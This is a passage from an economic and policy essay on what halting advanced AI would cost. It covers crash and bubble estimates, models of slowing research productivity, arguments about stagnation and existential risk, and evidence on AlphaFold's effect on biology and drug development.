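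Bloomberg's scenario is the closest to a halt because building stops and share prices fall. Its analyst Ana Galvao told Feng (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, that it would cost the world about $1.6 trillion in the first year and almost stop American growth. A real halt could be worse, because the scenario assumes a fairly modest 20% fall in shares and a temporary pause, whereas a ban on research might last for decades.

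For comparison, the OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2027. If a crash took 1.3 points off that, it would still grow by 2%. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, it shrank by about 3%. And if growth returned to normal the year after the crash, the world would reach each later level of income about five months late:

1.3 ÷ 3.3 × 12 months ≈ 5 months

A halt would cause a painful one-time loss, but that loss wouldn't make people permanently poor. That would happen only if growth stayed lower year after year, which depends on whether technology can keep improving without advanced AI.

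A banking crisis could make the damage last much longer. After 2008, when banks had lost heavily on mortgages and cut back their lending, American unemployment took about eight years to return to its previous level. Galvao warns that the losses in her scenario could be larger if they disrupted the banks. The hyperscalers are safer borrowers than the homebuyers of 2006. They entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to Moody's chief credit officer, cited by ifeng. Trouble is more likely to come from smaller data-centre companies that borrowed heavily and depend on one or two AI customers. Governments would find it harder to respond than in 2008 because, as the Bank of England points out, their debts have been growing.

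### If AI is already a bubble

Some of these losses may come even without a halt. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings think AI is a financial bubble. They estimate in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026) that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in revenue from it.

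The six firms will find it hard to earn back what they have spent, because companies expect chips to bring in revenue for only five or six years. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that the firms would need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years to break even on their spending so far, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their other businesses. They would need at least $520 billion in the next year, about three times their AI revenue this year. They also plan to keep building. Their forecast spending for 2026 to 2030 is $5.7 trillion, which would require at least $13.1 trillion in revenue over ten years, about as much as they earned from everything they sold in the past ten.

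The estimates depend on guesses about interest rates, taxes and how long chips last, but other analysts have reached similar results. In a follow-up, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), Bernstein and Cummings report that several independent estimates of the AI revenue needed by 2030 range from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year, or five to six times the present level on generous assumptions.

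Bernstein and Cummings compare AI to electricity, which supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. They worry that investors will lose patience before companies have learned to use AI well.

The economist Jason Furman is less sure. In a conversation published as Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, he recalls calling Tesla a bubble in 2017, after which its shares rose about 2,000%. He also thinks even a small chance of Anthropic taking over much of the economy could justify the company's price. A halt would remove that chance, so it would destroy more share value if Furman is right than if Bernstein and Cummings are.

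Suppose that a halt would cause a crash costing *L*, and that there is a probability *p* that a similar crash would happen within a few years anyway. The expected extra loss from the halt is then

*L* × (1 − *p*).

With Bloomberg's $1.6 trillion and an even chance of a crash, this comes to $0.8 trillion. The formula is crude. After an ordinary crash, the surviving companies could keep improving their models and perhaps recover, as Amazon did after 2000. A ban would prevent that, so *L* might be larger.

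An early crash could also cost less than a late one. Stopping at the end of 2026 would leave roughly $5 trillion of the planned $5.7 trillion unspent and avoid the debt that would have financed part of it. In *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance*, Wilkins quotes Baker, who thinks almost everyone would be better off if the bubble burst sooner. Continuing also has financial dangers. According to ifeng, the IMF thinks that an AI system getting out of control, or someone using AI for a devastating cyberattack, could destroy investors' confidence.

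### The dot-com bust and the unused fibre

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that grew much more slowly than they expected. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78%, and American shares lost more than $5 trillion in value. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought a majority of it for $250 million.

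Yet the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and output barely fell. Employment took longer to recover and did not regain its earlier peak until 2005. Most of the new fibre had never carried any traffic. Other companies bought it cheaply, and within a few years it was helping to bring YouTube and Netflix to people's homes. Krugman concludes that the internet was a big technology, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain.

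AI's data centres would leave less of lasting value than fibre networks, because fibre lasts for decades while chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years. According to the OECD, cited by Feng, the computing power per dollar of the most advanced AI chips has been growing by 49% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent on new chips five years from now would buy about seven times as much computing as it does today. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer. Old chips would too if a halt slowed the development of new ones, which seems likely because chip makers would lose much of the revenue that funds it.

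### Moving chips from training to inference

Most chips that train models can also run them, so a halt wouldn't have to leave them idle. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, so if it moved all of its research capacity to serving customers, it could handle about five times as much use.

Some demand for the extra capacity already exists, as OpenAI's shortage in September showed. If use of Anthropic's models grew by 47% a quarter, as its revenue did in the third quarter, customers would fill the extra capacity in about a year. But new models drove much of that growth. If use of an unchanged model grew by 47% a year instead, customers would take about four years to fill it, and by then many of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

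Anthropic could fill it sooner by cutting prices. If each 1% cut raised use by 2%, it could sell five times as much by cutting prices by about 55%, and its revenue would more than double. If each 1% cut raised use by only 1%, it would have to cut prices by 80% to sell that much, and its revenue wouldn't change. Furman's remark that older models are good enough for most purposes suggests that people would keep using frozen ones, but we can't infer from it how much more they would buy.

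A large part of existing data-centre capacity could probably move to inference within a few years, at lower prices. This would help the companies that own data centres, and their lenders, much more than the companies that build and equip them. If today's chips could meet demand until 2030, nobody would need to order many more. Nvidia, its Taiwanese suppliers and the builders would lose most of their AI business even if every existing data centre stayed busy.

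### A sudden halt and one with notice

Advance notice would reduce the damage. With five years' warning, a cloud company could run its present chips until they wore out, order fewer replacements and pay off its bonds from the revenue. Utilities could cancel power plants before building them. However, notice would do little for shareholders. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so most of the fall would come as soon as investors believed the halt would happen.

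A long notice period would also give companies a reason to train the most powerful models they could before the deadline, which is what the halt is meant to prevent. Governments could instead stop training at once and give the financial system time to adjust, for example by lending to sound companies that could not refinance their bonds. Taxpayers would then carry some of the risk, and many would resent rescuing some of the world's richest companies.

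Outside the AI companies, then, the critics' first argument holds in a much weaker form. A sudden halt could easily cause a recession in the United States and a worse one in South Korea or Taiwan, but if the banks held up, most economies would probably recover within a few years. The bigger danger is that the recession would lead governments to end the halt. People who lost their jobs a few months after governments banned AI research would blame the ban, even if a crash had been coming anyway. Governments would face the most pressure to repeal it in the first year or two, when there would be plenty of idle chips to restart training with.

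## Computer chips: would progress stall without advanced AI?

The critics' second argument is that giving up advanced AI would permanently slow technological progress, so that incomes would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 2%, or soon stop growing. After a century, incomes would be about seven times higher with 2% growth but only about 65% higher with 0.5% growth. The loss would increase every year, whereas a crash like the one Bloomberg modelled would be a single loss of about five months of world growth.

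Computer chips are a good test because engineers can count the transistors on a chip and chip companies publish their research spending. Since 1971 the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. That is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep up the pace of progress in computer chips. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies, including Intel, Fairchild and Samsung, and 11 companies that make equipment for chip factories. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. If that income is $50,000, then $100 million of spending counts as 2,000 researchers, even if some of the money went on microscopes. Less talented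 researchers usually earn less, so this method gives them less weight.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers, counted this way, rose by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at about the same pace. Research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving every ten years. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same figure.

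The number depends on whose research counts. It falls to 8 if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

The same economists repeated the exercise for crops, medicines and the whole American economy:

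| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn, with pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton, with pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
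| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Cotton is the only exception in the table, but research productivity in medicine also rose in some periods. The number of new drugs per researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then partly recovered. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, to more than eight in 1985, then fell to just over one by 2006. This suggests that ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

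American research effort rose by a factor of 23 while productivity growth stayed flat or declined, so research productivity fell across the whole economy. These figures matter most here because a decline within each field doesn't prove a decline overall. Inventors could keep overall research productivity steady by opening new fields as the easy ideas in old ones ran out, as they went from steam to electricity to semiconductors.

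Part of the measured decline comes from the choice of units, because Bloom and colleagues count a percentage improvement as an idea. A plant breeder who adds two bushels to an acre that yields 50 has improved it by 4%, but the same two bushels on an acre that yields 160 are an improvement of only 1.25%. The breeder has done equally well both times, but measured research productivity has fallen. The economists admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. But people are used to exponential growth, and pension funds and finance ministers plan for it.

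### The growth model

Bloom and colleagues explain these results with a simple equation:

*g* = α × *S* ÷ *A*^β

*A* is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much output a country gets from a given amount of labour and machinery. *g* is the yearly growth rate of *A*, *S* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements get harder as technology advances. If β is zero, improvements never get harder, and a fixed number of researchers can produce steady growth forever. If β is 3, then each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers.

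Long-run growth follows in three steps:

1. If *A* grows at a steady rate *g*, then *A*^β grows at β × *g*. For example, if *A* grows by 1% and β is 3, *A*³ grows by about 3%.
2. *g* can stay constant only if *S* grows as fast as *A*^β.
3. So if *n* is the growth rate of researchers, *n* = β × *g*, and therefore *g* = *n* ÷ β.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β for the whole economy by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell, about 5% a year, by the rate at which technology rose, about 1.5% a year. Their table gives the result as 3.4, which Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, rounds to 3.

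With β at 3, the model gives these results for different growth rates in the number of researchers. The last column assumes that technology initially grows by 1% a year.

| Researchers grow each year by | Long-run growth of technology | Level after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, the American average since the 1930s | 1.4% a year | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.33% a year | 1.8 |
| 0% | slows towards zero | 1.6 |
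| −0.5% | slows towards zero | 1.5 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, technology improves without limit but ever more slowly. It takes about 230 years to double, and almost 1,900 more to double again. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, technology levels off at about 1.9 times today's level.

The bottom three rows are surprisingly close together. A child born today would probably not notice the difference between a research workforce that grows by 1% a year and one that shrinks by 0.5%. The big gap is between these three and the top row, where the workforce grows by 4.3% a year. At that rate the number of researchers would rise about 70-fold in a century, and no country has that many people to spare, so without AI, growth would slow even if nobody banned it.

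Jones adds that the population may soon start to shrink. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay constant. In 2019 United Nations data, the United States had 1.8, China 1.7, Japan 1.4 and Italy 1.3, and rates in most rich countries have fallen since. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, incomes in Jones's model level off at 60 to 90% above today's, depending on how often researchers duplicate one another's work. Getting halfway there would take roughly 85 to 130 years. Incomes would level off even in older growth models, where improvements never get harder, but at 170% above today's.

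Chips would do much better than the economy as a whole. Their β is only about 0.2, because research productivity fell by 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%. Companies hired many chip researchers despite the falling returns because nearly every industry could use better chips. In the model, ten years with a constant number of researchers would make chips about 14 times as dense, compared with 32 times under Moore's Law. If a halt to AI cost chip makers so much revenue that they dismissed half their researchers, chips would still become about 4.5 times as dense. These figures leave out physical limits, such as the size of an atom.

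### AI as extra researchers

AI affects the equation through *S*. A machine that can do everything a researcher does counts as a researcher, and companies can build machines much faster than society can raise and train scientists. If AI made the effective number of researchers double every five years, *S* would grow by about 14% a year. Technology would then grow by 14 ÷ 3, or a little under 5% a year, which is about three times the historical rate.

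This is the best part of the critics' case because it gives a specific reason why advanced AI could do what no other research policy has done. But the 5% is probably too high, since thinking is only part of research. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many advanced AIs are available.

A narrow tool makes human researchers more productive without replacing them. If it does half of a researcher's tasks instantly, the researcher can at most double their output, since the other half takes as long as before. If the number of researchers stays constant, doubling each one's output eventually raises the level of technology by at most 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). A tool that does 90% of the tasks could raise output tenfold and technology by a factor of about 2.2. Both gains are worth having, but growth slows again after each.

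Tools have to keep improving to sustain growth. If better tools raise researchers' output by another 1% each year, the effect is the same as hiring 1% more researchers each year. A narrow-only rule would allow this continued improvement, while a strict freeze would mostly prevent it. AlphaFold offers the best evidence of how much specialised tools add in practice.

A freeze has the different advantage of keeping today's general-purpose agents, which already do some research. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same computing budget could run nearly eight times as many of these agents after five years and almost 60 times as many after ten. *S* could therefore grow quickly for a while under a freeze. But the agents would be no cleverer in 2036 than in 2026, so the tasks they couldn't do would slow the rest of the research. Hardware would also improve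 more slowly if chip makers lost their best customers.

### Peter Thiel's "total stagnation"

The investor Peter Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that the alternative to AI is "total stagnation". He thinks technology outside computing has advanced slowly since the 1970s. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he says universities award about 100 times as many doctorates as they did in the 1920s. Even if science moves as fast as it did then, he says, the average scientist is 99% less productive.

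Thiel is less enthusiastic about AI than his remark to Douthat suggests. In The Spectator's *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'* (2025), he says he dislikes much about it, including the prospect that a few companies will capture most of the gains. But he says that if society has no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

Thiel's own explanation of the slowdown suggests that technological progress might have a source other than AI. He blames a culture that avoids risk, grant committees that turn down eccentrics, and regulators, rather than a shortage of easy discoveries. As an investor in nuclear and biotech companies, he has seen "a decent number of pretty good ideas" that were very hard to get past the regulators. If he is right, governments could speed up technology without AI by changing the rules. If they left the rules alone, AI would produce more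 good ideas, but those ideas would face the same delays.

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also disputes that research returns are falling because of something inherent in ideas. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention an alternative explanation, that large companies may be spending more on research that protects their market position and less on research that improves their products. *Draft for comment* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. The growth model also allows continued progress, as long as research effort keeps growing.

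*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects that Thiel overlooks how small improvements combine into large ones. The objection is reasonable, but Bloom's figures for the whole economy still show a decline, even though they already include these combined effects.

"Total stagnation" is therefore an exaggeration. In the model, technology still improves by 50% over a century, even with a shrinking research workforce. The more serious worry for the dumb AI option is that a country may not be able to cope with growth of 0.3% a year.

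Thiel thinks the economy can't cope with stagnation for long, because so much of it, including budget deficits and student loans, relies on future growth. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year and pays 2% interest. If the economy also grows by 2%, the debt stays the same size relative to the economy as long as taxes cover all other spending. If growth falls to 0.5%, the government has to find another 1.5% of national income every year to keep the debt at that level, about half of what the United States spends on defence. Slow growth also tends to lower interest rates, which would make this easier.

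Thiel also expects people to fight more over money when they can get ahead only by taking from each other, and notes that inequality in America rose much faster after growth slowed. But he told The Spectator that globalisation caused the rise in inequality, so the rise isn't very good evidence about the effects of slow growth.

Japan is a more useful example. Its income per person has grown by less than 1% a year since the early 1990s, and its government debt has risen to more than twice its yearly output. Yet unemployment never went above about 5.5%, and Japan remained a peaceful democracy. However, it could import technology from faster-growing countries, which the whole world can't do. So a modern economy can work for decades with little growth, but we can't safely infer from Japan that every country could do so for centuries.

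### Stagnation as a danger in itself

Some critics think a world without advanced AI would be unsafe as well as slow. In *Pause for Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, there was a better than even chance that within 100 years humanity would be either dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or heading for an economic and political collapse like Venezuela's.

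These figures seem to favour AI, but Venezuela still has almost 30 million people and could recover. Extinction is much worse, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

Even if both outcomes were equally bad, Alexander's numbers would leave room for a temporary halt. A 50% risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 13% over 20 years. A halt of 20 years would then be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI to some level *x* that satisfies

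(1 − 0.13) × (1 − *x*) > 1 − 0.20,

which means that *x* has to be below about 8%. Cutting the risk from 20% to 8% in two decades is a lot to ask of safety researchers, but it isn't absurd. Alexander also expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become serious, so the first 20 years would be safer than this calculation assumes and the halt would need to achieve less.

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that humanity could get stuck at a dangerous level of technology. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall unless they keep going to the top. He argues that if technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels with no good replacement and eventually wrecked the climate.

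That example is good but incomplete, because a world stuck in the 1920s would also have had no nuclear weapons and no laboratories that could redesign a virus. People invented solar panels and hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other. Whether further progress makes people safer depends on which inventions come first, and nobody knows that in advance.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that most of the danger comes from technology. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and volcanoes, and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These numbers are educated guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the need for better asteroid defences is a weak reason to hurry. Slower progress would presumably also delay the other powerful technologies that worry Bostrom.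 Thiel dislikes the prospect of a "really lame world where nothing happens" but admits that such a world may be harder to blow up.

There is still a case for getting through the dangerous period quickly. Bostrom cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which is based on the assumption that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but shortens the time until people are rich enough to protect themselves. Vaccines against engineered viruses would be one such protection. However, narrow AI systems could help design them, so this argument counts against a strict freeze more than against a narrow-only rule.

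### Delay and permanent loss

Some people who care a great deal about the distant future consider permanent stagnation almost as bad as extinction. They reason that humanity could last a very long time and spread to other stars, but that it probably needs advanced AI to do so. In their view, a civilisation that stayed on Earth would achieve almost none of what it could have.

This argument works only if the stagnation is permanent. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and governments banned advanced AI for 500 of them. The ban would use up 0.00005% of the available time. If it reduced the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, it would be well worth making for anyone who counts future people equally. As Bostrom notes, he concluded in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely.

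A ban could become permanent if the authorities enforcing it grew too powerful to remove. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thiel's views, describes his similar fear of a global state that promises peace and safety but delivers stagnation. A world government that monitored every data centre might well find reasons to continue after the danger had passed. But this is an objection to how people enforce a halt, and states could inspect one another without a world government.

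Growth without AI could come from people who don't do research today. Jones points out that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is that of every country producing them. India employs only a few hundred researchers per million people, while South Korea employs more than 8,000. If the world's research workforce quadrupled over 70 years, growing by 2% a year, technology would end up about 77% better, compared with about 46% better if the workforce stayed constant. The extra growth would fade once poorer countries had caught up, but 70 years is long enough to learn quite a lot about AI safety.

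Human enhancement could increase researchers' ability instead of their number. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide humanity through the arrival of superintelligence. This would be slow, since a child conceived next year would be unlikely to lead a laboratory before the 2050s. Alexander thinks governments would be even more likely to ban genetic enhancement than AI. Enhancement would also create a group of people much smarter than everyone else, and some of the usual worries about superintelligence would apply to them.

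### What waiting costs people alive today

A delay that is negligible over a billion years still matters very much to a 70-year-old with cancer. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If the operation is getting safer, it makes sense to wait, but not so long that the patient dies first.

His model puts this trade-off into numbers. With the life expectancies he assumes, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a successful launch cuts the chance of dying in any one year from about 2.5% to about 0.07%. Let *P* be the probability that a launch kills everybody. Waiting one more year then raises life expectancy only if safety research lowers *P* during that year by more than roughly

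2.5% × (1 − *P*) − 0.07%.

If *P* is 20%, safety research has to reduce it by about 1.9 percentage points a year. If *P* starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is after nine or ten years, when it has fallen to about 19%. Bostrom's own results are similar. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

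The delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon removes the danger, so there is no need to wait long. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and people might as well launch while they are alive to benefit. The delay also gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future, because an extra thousand years of life is then worth less compared with surviving the next decade.

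These results depend on superintelligence curing ageing soon after it arrives. If new treatments still needed long trials, many of the people Bostrom hopes to save would die before receiving them. In a forum version of the paper, Bostrom also cautions that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries more about AI killing him before he is 65 than about dying of old age.

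Even so, Bostrom's argument is a serious challenge to proposals for a very long halt. About 62 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could save even a tenth of them, a 50-year delay would mean some 300 million preventable deaths. Advocates of restraint can reply that a failed launch would kill more than eight billion people. A 50-year halt would then save more of the people now alive if it reduced that risk by more than about four percentage points, though it would save fewer years of life than Bostrom hopes for.

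Bostrom would prefer to move quickly until AI reaches AGI, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A freeze in December 2026 would come slightly too early for him, since current models are not yet AGI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. He would object most to a freeze with no plan for ending it.

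## AlphaFold: how much a specialised system adds to science

Aguirre would give scientists better tools instead of AGI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that AI doesn't have to be a nuclear physicist to improve nuclear physics, because the world already has nuclear physicists. AlphaFold is a good test of this idea because it does one job, it solved a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years, and economists have had several years to measure what changed.

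### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, laboratories have worked out about 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins with a known sequence.

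AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the method. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The program searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It detects positions that tend to change together. If a mutation at one position usually comes with a mutation at another, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein.
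3. It builds a table of how every pair of amino acids is placed and adjusts the entries until they are consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. It treats the amino acids as loose pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and turns them into position. It repeats the whole process several times to refine the shape.
5. It gives each amino acid a score for how reliable its predicted position is.

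For a protein of 384 amino acids, this takes about a minute on one graphics chip.

The network learned from structures that laboratories had published by April 2018. DeepMind then had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and added the most reliable predictions to the training data. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, thousands of times less computation than the largest language models have used.

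Every two years, a competition called CASP tests how well programs predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best program.

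AlphaFold is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids it placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. It usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug binds to it.

AlphaFold counts as narrow because it only predicts protein structures. It can't suggest which protein to study or explain why one matters. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that evaluates science policy, says this kind of AI suits problems that slow a whole field, have a huge number of possible solutions and come with plenty of data. The data requirement can be the hardest to meet. At $100,000 each, the roughly 100,000 structures available when DeepMind built AlphaFold would have cost about $10 billion to produce, and few fields have a comparable dataset.

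### What changed in the laboratories

In *AI in Science* (2025), Ampudia Vicente and Richardson evaluated AlphaFold 2 for the Innovation Growth Lab, using 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold with ordinary research in structural biology, the study of protein shapes. They also measured the effects of other recent advances in the field, some of which used AI. To make the comparison fairer, they matched researchers whose careers had looked similar beforehand.

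| Outcome | AlphaFold users compared with ordinary structural biology |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | about twice as high |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a researcher's work | no clear difference |
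| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23–34% higher |

The other advances increased papers and citations by similar amounts, so on those measures AlphaFold looks like a very good new method but not a revolution. AlphaFold did better than the other advances on experimental structures, and its users studied more unusual proteins. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the methods and the report.

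The 45% figure probably overstates what AlphaFold caused. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson can't rule out that well-funded laboratories were quicker to adopt it. They also treat citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, though citing it doesn't always mean using it. Hill and Stein counted every structure in the main public database and found that laboratories submitted new ones at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before. If a third of the field had used AlphaFold and submitted 45% more structures because of it, the total should have risen by about 15%.

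AlphaFold did change how laboratories do the experiments. X-ray data don't show a protein's shape directly, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit. Before AlphaFold, this was often impossible for unusual proteins because nobody had solved the structure of a similar one. By early 2024, more than half of the unusual proteins that researchers solved this way had an AlphaFold prediction as the starting point.

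Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that didn't. About 8% of the 547,000 proteins in their sample had one in July 2021, so a prediction added little. AlphaFold gave the other 92% their first structure. Research on the second group then grew by 16 to 25% relative to the first, and the gap reached 35 to 40% by 2024. These figures exclude papers whose main purpose was to find a structure.

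One of the new papers was about how sperm and egg cells fuse. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, which they confirmed by experiment.

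An increase of about 20% in research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold amounts to about 10% more protein research overall, and less if some researchers merely switched from one group of proteins to the other. Proteins without a known structure were 92% of the sample but accounted for only roughly half of the research before AlphaFold, because each protein with a known structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers. A 10% increase across a large part of biology is a lot for one program, but much less than people expected in 2020, when a CASP assessor said that AlphaFold would "change everything".

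### From proteins to medicines

Most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Hill and Stein divide the development of such a drug into four stages. First, biologists find out which protein contributes to a disease. Then chemists search for a molecule that binds to it. Next, researchers test whether the molecule is toxic and how the body processes it, mostly in animals. Finally, doctors run clinical trials. The whole process usually takes 10 to 15 years.

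A predicted structure helps most in the second stage, designing the drug, because chemists can simulate which molecules might fit the protein before they make any. Yet Hill and Stein found no increase, up to 2024, in published tests of drug-like molecules on the proteins that AlphaFold had newly revealed. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies don't publish much of this work. Still, the result suggests that the first stage, learning what a protein does in a disease, is what limits progress. About 4,500 human proteins might be suitable drug targets, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them. For many of the rest, nobody has shown what the protein does in a disease, so chemists have little reason to design a drug for it.

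AlphaFold's commercial offshoot has also needed time. Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In November 2026 the company raised $5 billion and reported good results in preclinical research, but it was still preparing its first drugs for clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Other specialised systems have got further. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. It used another to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery, getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months instead of the usual three to five years. That saved 1.5 to 3.5 years, or roughly 10 to 35% of the whole development time.

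AJMC reports that in a trial of 71 patients, 17 took a placebo and three groups of 18 each took a different dose of the drug. Doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, this had risen by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare liver problems.

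These results are promising, but only 18 patients were on the highest dose, so a few unusual cases could explain much of the difference. Insilico began a larger trial in July 2026. It will give 320 patients in China either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, Drug Target Review reports.

As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is the closest to approval. It beat a rival pill in a direct comparison in June (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*), and regulators expect to decide on it in early 2027. But its inventors used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Other candidates have failed, including an AI-identified drug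 for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Bilodeau also reports that AI drugs have done better than ordinary drugs in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but that this advantage may not last in later phases. On the tracker's figures, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass phase 3. The chance of passing all three is therefore

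0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30 ≈ 6 to 7%.

Even if every AI drug passed phase 1, only 8 to 10% would get through all three phases. Most drugs fail in the later phases, which test whether they work in patients.

A structure predictor can't shorten a trial, find patients with a rare disease or build a factory that makes a pure drug in large quantities. More advanced AI would have to wait for the trials too, which weakens the critics' claim that medicine needs such AI. But it could help a lot if it understood diseases well enough to pick better targets. If it doubled the success rate in phase 2, twice as many drugs would reach the market from the same number of candidates, as long as the success rate in phase 3 stayed the same.

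### Weather forecasts

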